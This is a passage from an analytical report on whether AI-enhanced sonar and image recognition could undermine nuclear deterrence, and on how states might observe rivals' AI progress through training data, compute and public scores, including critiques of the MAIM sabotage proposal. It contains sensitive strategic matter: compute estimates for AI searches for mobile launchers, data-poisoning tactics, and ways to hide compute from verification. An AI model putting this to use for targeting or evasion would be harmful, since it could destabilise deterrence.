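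Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, had already argued that "technologies of misdirection are winning". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the resulting idea of AI as a "fog of war machine". For example, AI could plan the movements of decoys so that they behave like real launchers. Lin adds that a defender knows its own weapons best and can test countermeasures on them, while the attacker must plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet.

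An invisible upgrade weakens that advantage, because the defender cannot test its decoys against an algorithm it has never seen. A decoy that fools the defender's own software may not fool the attacker's. But the attacker cannot test its algorithm against the real decoys either, so if the upgrade fails, it may not find out until after the strike.

### Why Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect deterrence to survive

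Lalwani and Winter-Levy think nuclear deterrence will probably hold, mainly because an attacker must find and destroy all of the defender's nuclear forces at once with no rehearsal, while the defender only has to make the attacker doubt that the strike would succeed. Cheap countermeasures can create that doubt, so the defender does not need to match the attacker's AI.

They also doubt that leaders would act on what a computer told them. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons, and then risk the country by acting on it. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not use them against the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want another war or the blame for starting one.

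Their main reservation is that a rival might adapt too slowly, especially if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Even then, they expect armed forces to adopt new technology much more slowly than laboratories invent it, because doctrine, testing and planning take time. That is reasonable for a whole new plan of attack, but an update to image-analysis software that analysts already use could spread much faster.

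Kallenborn is less reassured, because an attacker could wait for a brief moment when it happened to know where every weapon was. In a crisis, neither government would know whether such a moment had come. Either might disperse its forces as a precaution and so alarm the other. This could happen even if the software did not work, as long as one side suspected that it did.

### What destroying 90 percent would be worth

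Lieber and Press see much more reason for concern about the survival of nuclear forces. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) summarises their view that innovation has "dramatically improved" states' ability to launch disarming attacks. Their evidence is strongest for silos and for small arsenals such as North Korea's. The hardest case is submarines, which Snyder and Pelopidas raise in *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange of letters that includes a reply from Lieber and Press. They object that the original article gives no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. This objection does not affect the argument about silos, so the two sides may disagree less about technology than about how much of it applies to a country with many submarines in deep water.

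They also disagree about the value of a partly successful strike. If a rival had 300 warheads and an attacker destroyed 90 percent of them, the remaining 30 would be enough to devastate any country. Most academic specialists conclude that the attacker would have gained nothing useful, and that trying to destroy a larger share only makes both sides more nervous. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper from a 2023 symposium in Japan, describes an "optimistic" school that goes further and holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

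The opposing view, damage limitation, has long been US government policy. Its supporters think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. On this view, destroying 98 percent of the 300 warheads instead of 90 percent, which would leave six instead of thirty, is a major achievement even though six could still kill millions.

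The dispute matters a great deal for invisible upgrades because they tend to reduce the number of surviving weapons rather than eliminate them. The new fuze cut the expected number of surviving Russian silos from 34 to about three. That is a large gain for a government trying to limit damage, but not enough for one that needs every silo destroyed. Russian planners cannot tell from the warhead which aim the Americans have.

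## The target data that algorithms need, and whether its collection can be seen

Recognition software learns from examples, so a state that wants to recognise a rival's launchers or submarines first needs pictures or recordings of them. Ships, aircraft and satellites gather many of these in view of other states. The rival might therefore notice the data being collected even if it cannot see the new algorithm.

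### Why nuclear forces make poor training material

General-purpose AI models are trained on enormous numbers of public pictures, but few of these show any particular weapon. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, point out that a leading image generator can draw a convincing armoured vehicle but captures little of the difference between specific types.

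Nuclear forces offer few examples for training algorithms. Britain has only four missile submarines, and a refit can change the tones a rival uses to recognise one. The Missouri researchers had 94 missile bases to train on, and the bases stayed in one place. But mobile launchers spend much of their time in garages, and their crews use nets and covers to change how they look.

Radar needs the most examples, because a vehicle's radar image changes with the direction of view and networks do poorly at angles missing from their training images, as Shaya found. Suppose a library needs images of a launcher from every five degrees around it and at four downward angles, 288 views in all. If satellites catch a launcher outdoors once a day, from a random view each time, they will collect 90 percent of the views in a little under two years. Collecting all of them will take about five years on average,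 because most later images will repeat views already collected.

The missing views are dangerous because they are easy to overlook. When Shaya's network had no images of a vehicle from a given angle, it often mistook that vehicle for one it did have. It still identified the other vehicles correctly 69 to 86 percent of the time, so an analyst would think the software worked fairly well at that angle. Shaya suggests that the software measure how much each image differs from the nearest library entry and pass doubtful cases to a person. This would help in peacetime but would add minutes of delay during a strike.

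States build libraries of target data in several ways. They can scan a captured or purchased vehicle with airborne radar from every side. They can study photographs of parades, such as the one in Beijing in September 2025 where China showed its new DF-61 mobile missile, although a clean truck on an avenue looks very different from one under camouflage netting seen from above. They also use satellites to photograph garrisons repeatedly. This gives a rival almost no warning, because the satellites would take these pictures anyway to count weapons.

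### MSTAR and the vehicles nobody lists

The best-known radar collection is MSTAR, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), it was the first public dataset for recognising targets in radar images. An aircraft recorded vehicles from almost every degree of the compass. The standard test uses a bulldozer and nine vehicles of Soviet design, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, troop carriers and a mobile anti-aircraft gun.

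A foreign satellite might have photographed Soviet vehicles in a field and perhaps an aircraft circling them. A test of a new radar, or pilots learning to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones, could have looked the same. Once DARPA published the images, anyone could see that the Americans were working on automatic recognition, but the vehicles listed suggested a land battle and included no nuclear launcher.

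Published lists are poor evidence of what a state can recognise. In 2021 Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described a radar system for the US Army that could identify 34 military ground vehicles. According to its slides, the laboratory chose these vehicles so that the list could remain unclassified. Outsiders therefore cannot infer that no American system recognises launchers just because the list omits them.

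Radar collection is also rare enough in public research to be noticeable in principle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* suggests that the cost of flying a radar is probably a key reason researchers still used MSTAR after more than 20 years. But an air force that already flies radar aircraft every day can add a few passes over a parked vehicle without outsiders noticing a change.

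### USNS Impeccable near Hainan

On 8 March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the American ship USNS Impeccable about 75 miles south of Hainan Island. Two of them stopped in its path and forced it to halt. Chinese crewmen also used poles to try to snag the ship's towed sonar array, according to *Chinese Vessels Shadow, Harass Unarmed U.S. Survey Ship* (Garamone, 2009). China's foreign ministry called the American account "flatly inaccurate".

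The location makes an interest in submarines very likely. China had been building up its naval base at Yulin, on Hainan. Kristensen (2009), in *US-Chinese Anti-Submarine Cat and Mouse Game in South China Sea*, describes satellite photographs that show a missile submarine there in February 2008 and two new attack submarines that September. Kristensen adds that the US Navy was collecting data on the submarines and the seafloor to detect the submarines in peacetime and hunt them more efficiently in a war.

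Sources disagree about what the ship was doing that day. Odom (2010), a US Navy lawyer writing in a personal capacity, insists in *The True "Lies" of the Impeccable Incident* that it was conducting routine military surveillance, not a survey. AMTI, a maritime project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that it was believed to be surveying the waters around the base. The Pentagon's own news story called it a survey ship in the headline and an "oceanographic ship" in the text, then quoted a spokesman who described it as a surveillance ship that gathers underwater acoustic data. The label matters legally because a coastal state can refuse permission for scientific research within 200 nautical miles of its shore, while the United States holds that military surveillance there needs no permission.

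A towed array that picks up a passing submarine helps the Navy track it that day, and the recording can also go into a library used to train software years later. China could see the ship and the cable and probably concluded that the Americans wanted to hear its submarines, but it almost certainly knew that already. The ship's presence gave no indication of how well the Navy could analyse the recordings.

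### Chinese research ships

Sonar operators also need data on the sea itself, because temperature, salinity and the shape of the seabed determine where sound travels. A submarine commander can use the same data to choose a hiding place.

*China's Distant-Ocean Survey Activities* (Martinson and Dutton, 2018) put the number of Chinese research ships working in distant waters at five to ten on any given day. A later Reuters investigation, carried by the Taipei Times (2026), analysed more than five years of movements by 42 Chinese research ships in the Pacific, Indian and Arctic oceans. Many sailed back and forth in tight lines, as ships do when they map the seabed. They worked near Guam, Hawaii and Taiwan, and near approaches to the Strait of Malacca. At least eight had mapped the seabed, and another ten had carried equipment for doing so.

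China also has hundreds of sensors, buoys and seabed arrays in the Pacific, and another array around India and Sri Lanka. They are part of a project called "transparent ocean", which a scientist at Ocean University of China proposed around 2014. Chinese institutes describe the data as real-time, but some naval experts doubt this because it is hard to send data quickly from underwater.

Much of this work has ordinary explanations. Some surveys cover fishing grounds or areas where China holds mineral prospecting contracts, and the sensors do measure the climate. Other evidence points to a military use. In 2017 officials in Shandong, the province that helped pay for the project, said it was meant to "ensure maritime defense and security". When one ship crossed the waters between Sri Lanka and Indonesia in March 2025, its university described mud surveys and climate research, but a paper co-written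 by the university's academics shows that the ship also mapped the deep sea extensively.

Even if the surveys were confirmed to be military, it would still be unclear whether China wants to hunt American missile submarines, hide its own or find routes into the open Pacific. Suppose that a state preparing to hunt missile submarines would certainly run such surveys, and that a trading power with a growing navy and no such plan would run them with 80 percent probability. By Bayes' rule, seeing the surveys would multiply the odds that a state is preparing a hunt by only 1.25. Repeated surveys outside a rival's missile submarine base would be stronger evidence, because a state without such a plan would have less reason to run them there.

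Observers can also track some countries' surveys more easily than others. The United States typically surveys with military vessels, which may switch off the tracking signal that Reuters used. Chinese civilian ships sometimes switch theirs off too, so the total is probably too low.

### Contracts for labelling satellite images

Images are of little use for ordinary training until someone labels what is in them. For *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020), a professional labelling service marked about 14,700 aircraft in 253 satellite scenes, and both the service and the researchers checked the results. Governments label images on a much larger scale. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, announced a labelling programme worth about $700 million.

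Rivals could learn from this that the agency was investing heavily in image recognition, but not which objects it wanted to recognise. Labellers might be marking ships, airfields, tanks or flooded houses, since the agency supports disaster relief as well as military targeting. Even at $10 a label, 10,000 labelled pictures of launchers would cost $100,000, or one seven-thousandth of the programme's total. A rival would need the list of objects, which it might get from a spy or a careless contractor but not from the price.

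Labelling contracts may also become a weaker sign as software takes over labelling. Fokkinga and colleagues used one AI model to caption their photographs and another to draw boxes around the vehicles in their generated images. The boxes looked accurate when the team inspected them.

### Whether simulation can replace collection

A state that could train on artificial images would have much less to collect. Fokkinga and colleagues tested this with 15 types of military vehicle, including the Leopard and T-90 tanks. They used either eight or 24 real photographs of each type to adapt an image generator, which then produced 150 new pictures per type. They also rendered pictures from three-dimensional computer models. The table gives the scores of detectors trained on each mixture and tested on 449 other real photographs, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

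| Training pictures | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated pictures only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Rendered pictures only | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and rendered | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Artificial pictures did poorly alone but added a lot to a small set of real ones. When outlines from the computer models also controlled the vehicles' position, artificial pictures combined with eight photographs reached 82.7, nearly the score from 24 real photographs. The artificial pictures therefore replaced about two-thirds of the real ones. But the photographs came from the web and were mostly close-ups, and a launcher is much harder to recognize from orbit.

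RarePlanes found a similar pattern in satellite images. Detectors trained only on simulated scenes scored 55 to 75 percent as high as those trained on real ones. Adding a tenth of the real images raised this to between 91 and 96 percent.

Simulated radar images have improved quickly, but networks trained on them can still do badly when the simulations do not closely match the real vehicles. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) examined earlier work in which such networks had identified 91 percent of real vehicles. The simulations in that work had copied the test vehicles down to their equipment. When Camus and colleagues stopped centring the vehicles exactly and added versions of two of them with different equipment, the best score fell to 49 percent. They then made simulations from ready-made computer models on the internet, as a state might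 for a vehicle it had never examined, and the method that had scored 91 percent scored 20 percent.

Their improved method reached 75 percent. It randomly varied the radar's resolution, the noise, the brightness of the ground and the vehicle's position, so that real images would look like one more variation. A larger French team that included all three of them raised the score to 87 percent in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026). The team also used models from the internet, and simulated how radar waves bounce between a vehicle and rough ground. Without those bounces, the score was about 78 percent. The 2022 simulations took two weeks on two ordinary computers, while the new program made the same number of images in about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. The French defence ministry funded the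 work.

Networks trained on real MSTAR images score about 99 percent, but this overstates how well they would recognise other vehicles, because they are tested largely on the vehicles they trained on. In the 2022 paper, a network trained on real images of one T-72 tank recognised 93 percent of new images of the same tank but only 72 percent of images of other T-72s with different equipment. The network trained on simulations recognised 77 percent of T-72 images overall. For a vehicle whose exact equipment is unknown, simulation may already be about as good as a small collection of real images.

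A state can also train software to find vehicles in a landscape. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) inserted simulated vehicles into real radar images of countryside and towns. Their better detector scored 91 out of 100 at finding real vehicles in other real scenes, under a lenient standard for how precisely it had to locate them. The only real images it needed for training were of places without targets. Collecting such images would not suggest an interest in nuclear launchers.

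These results make data collection a less reliable warning sign, at least for vehicles. An attacker could build a computer model from the shape in a parade photograph and use it to generate hundreds of thousands of radar images. The attacker would still need real images to test the software. Camus and colleagues noticed in 2022 that the networks that failed on real vehicles had seemed to train well. But a test set can be much smaller than a training set, and an attacker might already have one.

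Submarines are probably harder to simulate. The strength of each tone a submarine emits depends on how a particular pump wears and how well its mountings absorb vibration, which an outsider could hardly work out from photographs of the hull. Recording real submarines will therefore likely remain necessary, and someone has to bring a hydrophone close enough to do it.

### What archives already hold

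A state can also train new software on old data. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's public archive (AFRL) lists about twenty collections of radar and other sensor data, including MSTAR, and secret archives are presumably far larger. The US Navy has been recording submarines since the 1950s. If the Navy trains a better algorithm on recordings from a decade ago, rivals will see no new data collection.

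Archived data are least useful for new weapons and for old ones that have changed. An increase in collection after a rival launches a new class of submarine would therefore be expected, and would mostly show that the collector's archive had a gap. A lack of collection against an old class may mean that the archive is already complete.

### How the target can spoil the data

A defender can keep some signals out of a rival's archive by saving certain radar and radio settings, called wartime reserve modes, for war. Software trained to recognise a missile unit by its radio traffic would have no examples of the new settings. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli aircraft suffered heavy losses partly because their warning receivers and jammers could not cope with the radar of the Soviet-made SA-6 missile. The SA-6 was a new weapon rather than an old one in a reserve mode, but it caused trouble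 for the same reason. The drawback of reserve modes is that crews can seldom practise with them, and a rival will record them as soon as a war begins.

Some forces instead distort what rivals record. American stealth fighters often fly in peacetime with small radar reflectors, which help air traffic controllers see them and keep others from measuring how little radar they normally reflect. A navy could similarly run noisemakers on its submarines when foreign ships are listening.

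Changing a launcher's appearance is cheaper. The T-72 results suggest that different external equipment can lower a network's accuracy by about 20 points. *SAIPAS* (2025) uses the MSTAR images to simulate physical alterations meant to fool radar recognition from any viewing angle. Such alterations are much easier to simulate than to make robust enough to survive mud and a drive through a forest. An attacker can also prepare for the alterations it anticipates. Camus and colleagues, for example, plan to train on vehicles with turrets turned and fuel tanks removed.

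A defender can also plant misleading data, a tactic called data poisoning when the aim is to corrupt what an algorithm learns. Shaya's results suggest a simple way to do this. On the newer of the two radar collections, a network could identify the vehicle 63 percent of the time from the background alone. If a missile force always parked its launchers beside the same kind of trailer in peacetime, a rival's network might learn to look for the trailer. The crews could then leave it behind in a crisis. An engineer could discover the problem by testing the network with the trailer blanked out, but would first have to suspect it.

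Training data may also include false pictures. In 2012 North Korea paraded long-range missiles that several Western analysts judged to be mock-ups, on real trucks. Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, expects armed forces to use large numbers of AI-generated images for deception. These could end up in training sets made from public pictures, like the one Fokkinga and colleagues used. An intelligence agency can avoid most of them by training on images from its own satellites, which a defender would have to deceive with physical decoys.

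## Computing power and AI progress as warning signs

Watching for data collection gives a rival only weak clues to a new algorithm. The rival could instead watch compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The largest AI data centres draw as much electricity as small cities, and several research groups track them from public sources. Other signs of AI progress are also public, such as new models' scores on standard tests, hiring by laboratories and military contracts.

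### Measuring a data centre from outside

Chip sales give the broadest picture of AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated in January 2026 that the AI chips sold so far had the computing capacity of 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. It based the estimate on financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

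Satellite images help to show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch's researchers count and measure the cooling fans, then use a model fitted to hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this estimate gives the site's power. Dividing that by the power needed for each chip and its supporting equipment gives the number of chips.

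At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model put the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where they could check the model against other evidence, its results were 77 to 118 percent of the comparison figures. They expect four in five of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but they have made larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook the type of cooling equipment and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings with no obvious fans outside can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

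The method also works in China, where fewer permits are public. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. The researchers judged that a building was operating when the images showed coloured smears on its cooling fans, a sign that the blades were turning, or when cars appeared outside. By August 2026 they estimated that the site drew 170 MW and had computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. They expect another building to start up this month, partly because the local government announced in September that it had passed a completion check.

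Finding a site is harder than measuring it. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and many data centres below 100 MW are missing.

### Compute that a state tries to hide

Google was not trying to hide its cooling towers in Omaha, but researchers who design international agreements to limit AI have to consider governments that would cheat. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed agreements and asked which parts would stop working as the compute needed for a violation shrank. They concluded that inspectors would first lose the ability to find hidden chips, but could still control the chips they knew about and track new ones.

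By one estimate, satellites can reliably detect only data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones look much like other buildings and employ fewer people who might talk. Sales records also leave gaps. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the others belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

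Following chips from the factory looks more promising than searching for undeclared data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. By Epoch's rule of thumb, a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $26 billion, so $3 billion would buy about 115 MW. Satellites would probably find that much equipment on one site, but might miss it if the owner spread it over a dozen buildings.

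Inspectors inside data centres would learn more than outside observers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous checks of how declared clusters use their chips, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. But it would give inspectors less physical access to sites that matter to national security, where a government would presumably run its targeting software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds aerial infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites, but acknowledges that underwater or otherwise well-hidden data centres would still be hard to find.

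These proposals were meant to stop dangerous general-purpose AI, and a launcher detector would fall almost entirely outside them. The draft treaty targets large-scale training. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis, but the Missouri team trained its missile-base detector in a day on a single server of these cards.

### How few chips a launcher search needs

Running a trained detector is also cheap. The Missouri search of south-eastern China scored 19.7 million windows. A typical image-recognition network of that period needs about 8 billion operations per window, so the whole search took about

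8 × 10⁹ × 19.7 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so at full speed it would finish the search in 80 seconds. Programs rarely run a chip at full speed. At a tenth of that speed the search would take 13 minutes, and at a fortieth a little under an hour. The whole Horinger site could in theory do it in a thousandth of a second.

An attacker hunting for launchers would want to search more land repeatedly, with sharper images. The table assumes that chips run at a tenth of full speed and must finish each search in half an hour.

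| Search | Operations | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| South-eastern China, one-metre images | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | fewer than one |
| All of China, one-metre images | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | about 50 |
| All of China, 0.3-metre images | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | about 530 |
| The same with a network ten times as large | 1.9 × 10²¹ | about 5,300 |

Even 5,300 chips would draw only about 5 MW, half of what Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find. No state is known to have satellites that could photograph all of China that sharply every half hour, so a lack of images would limit an attacker long before a lack of chips did.

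A large general-purpose model that reasoned about each image would need far more compute per window. But the attacker could use a small network to discard nearly all the windows, as the Missouri researchers did, and run the large model only on the few thousand remaining candidates.

Developing the software takes more compute than running it, because engineers train many versions and discard most of them. Even so, a hundred training runs like the Missouri team's would occupy one server for about three months. A state would need a large data centre only if it wanted to derive the detector from a frontier AI model or have AI systems do the engineering.

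### What the chips are for

Even an exact count of a state's chips would not show what they are used for. Companies are rapidly building data centres, mainly to sell AI services. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 10 percent a month. A secret military project that used a tenth of the largest site's capacity would equal about one month of ordinary growth.

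The project's power draw would also fall within the measurement error. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of capacity, so a project using a thousand H100s' worth would draw about 2 MW. If Epoch's estimate of 170 MW is off by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from 120 to 240 MW. A government that borrowed chips already running for somebody else would add nothing to the total.

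Governments have little better information about how compute is used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China uses its compute without requiring sellers to identify their customers. That requirement would work best for chips that Chinese companies buy or rent from abroad, and would reveal little about what Huawei runs on its own chips in Inner Mongolia.

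Hiring and contracts are better evidence of what an AI project is for, but they reveal little detail. A military contract may give the supplier and the price without the targets, as in the American labelling programme. Two of the eight verification proposals would monitor where AI researchers work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made a similar inference when he noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A similar silence among AI researchers would be harder to interpret today, because AI companies keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

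### The same performance for less compute

Algorithmic progress also weakens the link between compute and capability every year, because better methods give the same AI performance for less compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that training a model to a given level of capability takes about six times less compute each year. If that continued, a capability that takes a one-gigawatt data centre to train today would need one of less than 10 MW in a little over two and a half years, and a rival watching only for gigawatt sites could miss it.

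The cost of using a model has fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, slowing to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

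*The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall lower, at five- to tenfold. Both figures reflect companies' pricing decisions as well as technical progress, since a company may charge a premium for a new ability and cut it when competitors catch up. Neither figure covers finding a truck in a radar image, where a shortage of training pictures may hold progress back more than the cost of compute does. Launcher detectors may therefore not improve at the same rate.

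Falling costs have not made AI companies spend less. *The Price of Progress* found that running the standard tests costs as much as before or more, because the newest models are larger and do more computation on each question. Compute therefore remains a fair guide to who is developing the most capable models, but a poor guide to who can match the best models from a year or two ago.

### Public scores and the delay before military use

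Scores on public tests measure capability directly, so they avoid some of these problems. But they cover only the models that laboratories let others test, and the leading laboratories keep stronger ones to themselves. A government that worked closely with a laboratory could be using a model before rivals saw the model's scores.

More often, military gains come after public progress, because armed forces adopt software more slowly than laboratories develop it. The US Navy's sonar upgrade took about four years from approval to its largest measured gain, while new image software might take weeks. A rival that saw public scores jump could therefore expect better military software, but could not tell whether it would arrive in a month or in five years. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy does not rule out short periods in which one state can track another's submarines much better than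 usual. Public scores would not show when such a period began or ended.

### The "Superintelligence Strategy" proposal

The most discussed plan for monitoring rivals' AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of a company that labels data for AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they fear that a state with sole control of it could dominate the others, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless.

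*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if necessary. A state that expected this would not make the attempt. Deterrence works only if rivals notice the attempt in time and don't mistake ordinary data centres for part of one. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version published in TIME for a general audience, therefore calls for more surveillance of adversaries' AI programmes. The original paper also suggests making data centres more transparent and, later, letting AI systems carry out inspections.

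In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals cannot see enough of each other's AI progress. Compute, chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because new algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less infrastructure than American companies used for comparable models, and senior American policymakers said it surprised them. Progress may also be too fast for intelligence services to follow, and it happens in many laboratories at once. Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods, so monitoring could itself raise tension.

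Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. Arnold imagines that China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and that Washington mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and attacks. In the opposite case, American agencies miss a new model design and react too late. False alarms would probably outnumber real ones if attempts to build superintelligence are rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given year that a rival is making such an attempt. Suppose also that intelligence services would notice a real attempt 90 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Only about one alarm in six would be real.

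Other critics focus on what would trigger the sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts the scheme with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger for a response, a nuclear attack, is unmistakable. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, calls the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor in *Refining MAIM*. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will know how far their rivals have advanced and will recognise when one is nearing the threshold of superintelligence.

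### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war. But they argue that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without their deterrence scheme, and that frightened states would spy on and sabotage one another anyway. The scheme would at least give states a reason to accept inspections, which they would be unlikely to accept otherwise. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested them.

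Their most useful argument about visibility is that a rival could find an advanced AI project and probably spy on it. Developing the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and most laboratories guard their secrets poorly. Epoch's measurements support the claim about large sites.

Their clearest red line, however, is hard to detect from outside a data centre. They would treat "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that AI systems carry out with no human help, as grounds for sabotage. A data centre full of automated researchers has the same fans, generators and substation as one that answers customers' questions, so only a spy, a hacker or an inspector could tell them apart. The reply makes a reasonable case that states would try to watch one another, but it does not answer Arnold's main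 objection.

The scheme would help even less with the upgrades described in earlier sections. A state could improve its sonar or image analysis with a few hundred chips without approaching the red line. If its rivals learned to treat low data-centre activity as reassuring, they might be less prepared for the upgrade than if they had not been watching.

### Progress without new data centres

Some researchers expect AI to improve very quickly through software alone. Their argument starts from the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency, which human researchers have found with some help from AI. If AI systems could do this research themselves, a laboratory could run thousands of copies on chips it already owned. The better methods they found would produce better AI researchers, which would find further improvements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe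 how this prospect encourages governments to race, since the first to reach it might gain a decisive military advantage. They doubt that the winner could dominate other states, and they warn that expecting such dominance could tempt a state into preventive war.

If the argument is right, AI capability would rise sharply without any increase in the number of chips, and satellite images would show nothing new. The main reason for doubt is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips might soon have more ideas than it could test, and progress would slow until it added chips. The size of this effect is unsettled. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that AI could not yet automate AI research.

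Public test scores could give some warning. In simulations, Epoch's researchers reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. By then, a laboratory moving at double speed would be only about three months ahead of the normal trend. Over three months at that speed, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.6. Three months at ten times the normal speed would bring two and a half years of progress, although outsiders would presumably notice so large a jump sooner.

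This only works if the laboratory publishes its scores. A laboratory that had automated its research would have good reasons not to, especially if rivals had threatened to sabotage it. Customers might then notice a change before it was visible in satellite images. A laboratory that moved most of its chips from selling services to research would have to raise prices, limit use or delay new products. Companies also do these things for ordinary reasons, so such changes would be weak evidence at best.

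David Abecassis, a critic of the scheme, thinks that automated research could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. The difference would matter little to rivals with only satellite images, because the images would not show when the process had begun.

### What compute can still show

Compute is better evidence of what a state can do than of what it has done. Epoch estimates that Horinger has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A state that has no data centre of that class, and no access to one elsewhere, is unlikely to be training the most advanced models or running a vast automated research programme. A rival can rule out both with some confidence without knowing what happens inside the state's data centres.

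A low count of a state's chips rules out little, because the state can rent chips abroad or download models that others have published. A few hundred chips would be enough to search a whole country's images, so a chip count reveals almost nothing about whether Pakistan, for example, has good software for finding Indian launchers. The satellites Pakistan can use and the recordings it has been able to collect are better evidence.

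Data centre buildings give early notice of future computing capacity. Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and rivals could watch throughout. Two years is long enough for a missile force to cover its patrol roads but, by Pimpale's estimate, much too short to replace a class of noisy submarines. A navy that waited for data centres to appear before it began quieting its submarines would therefore start too late.

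## How states reveal, discover and insure against upgrades they cannot count

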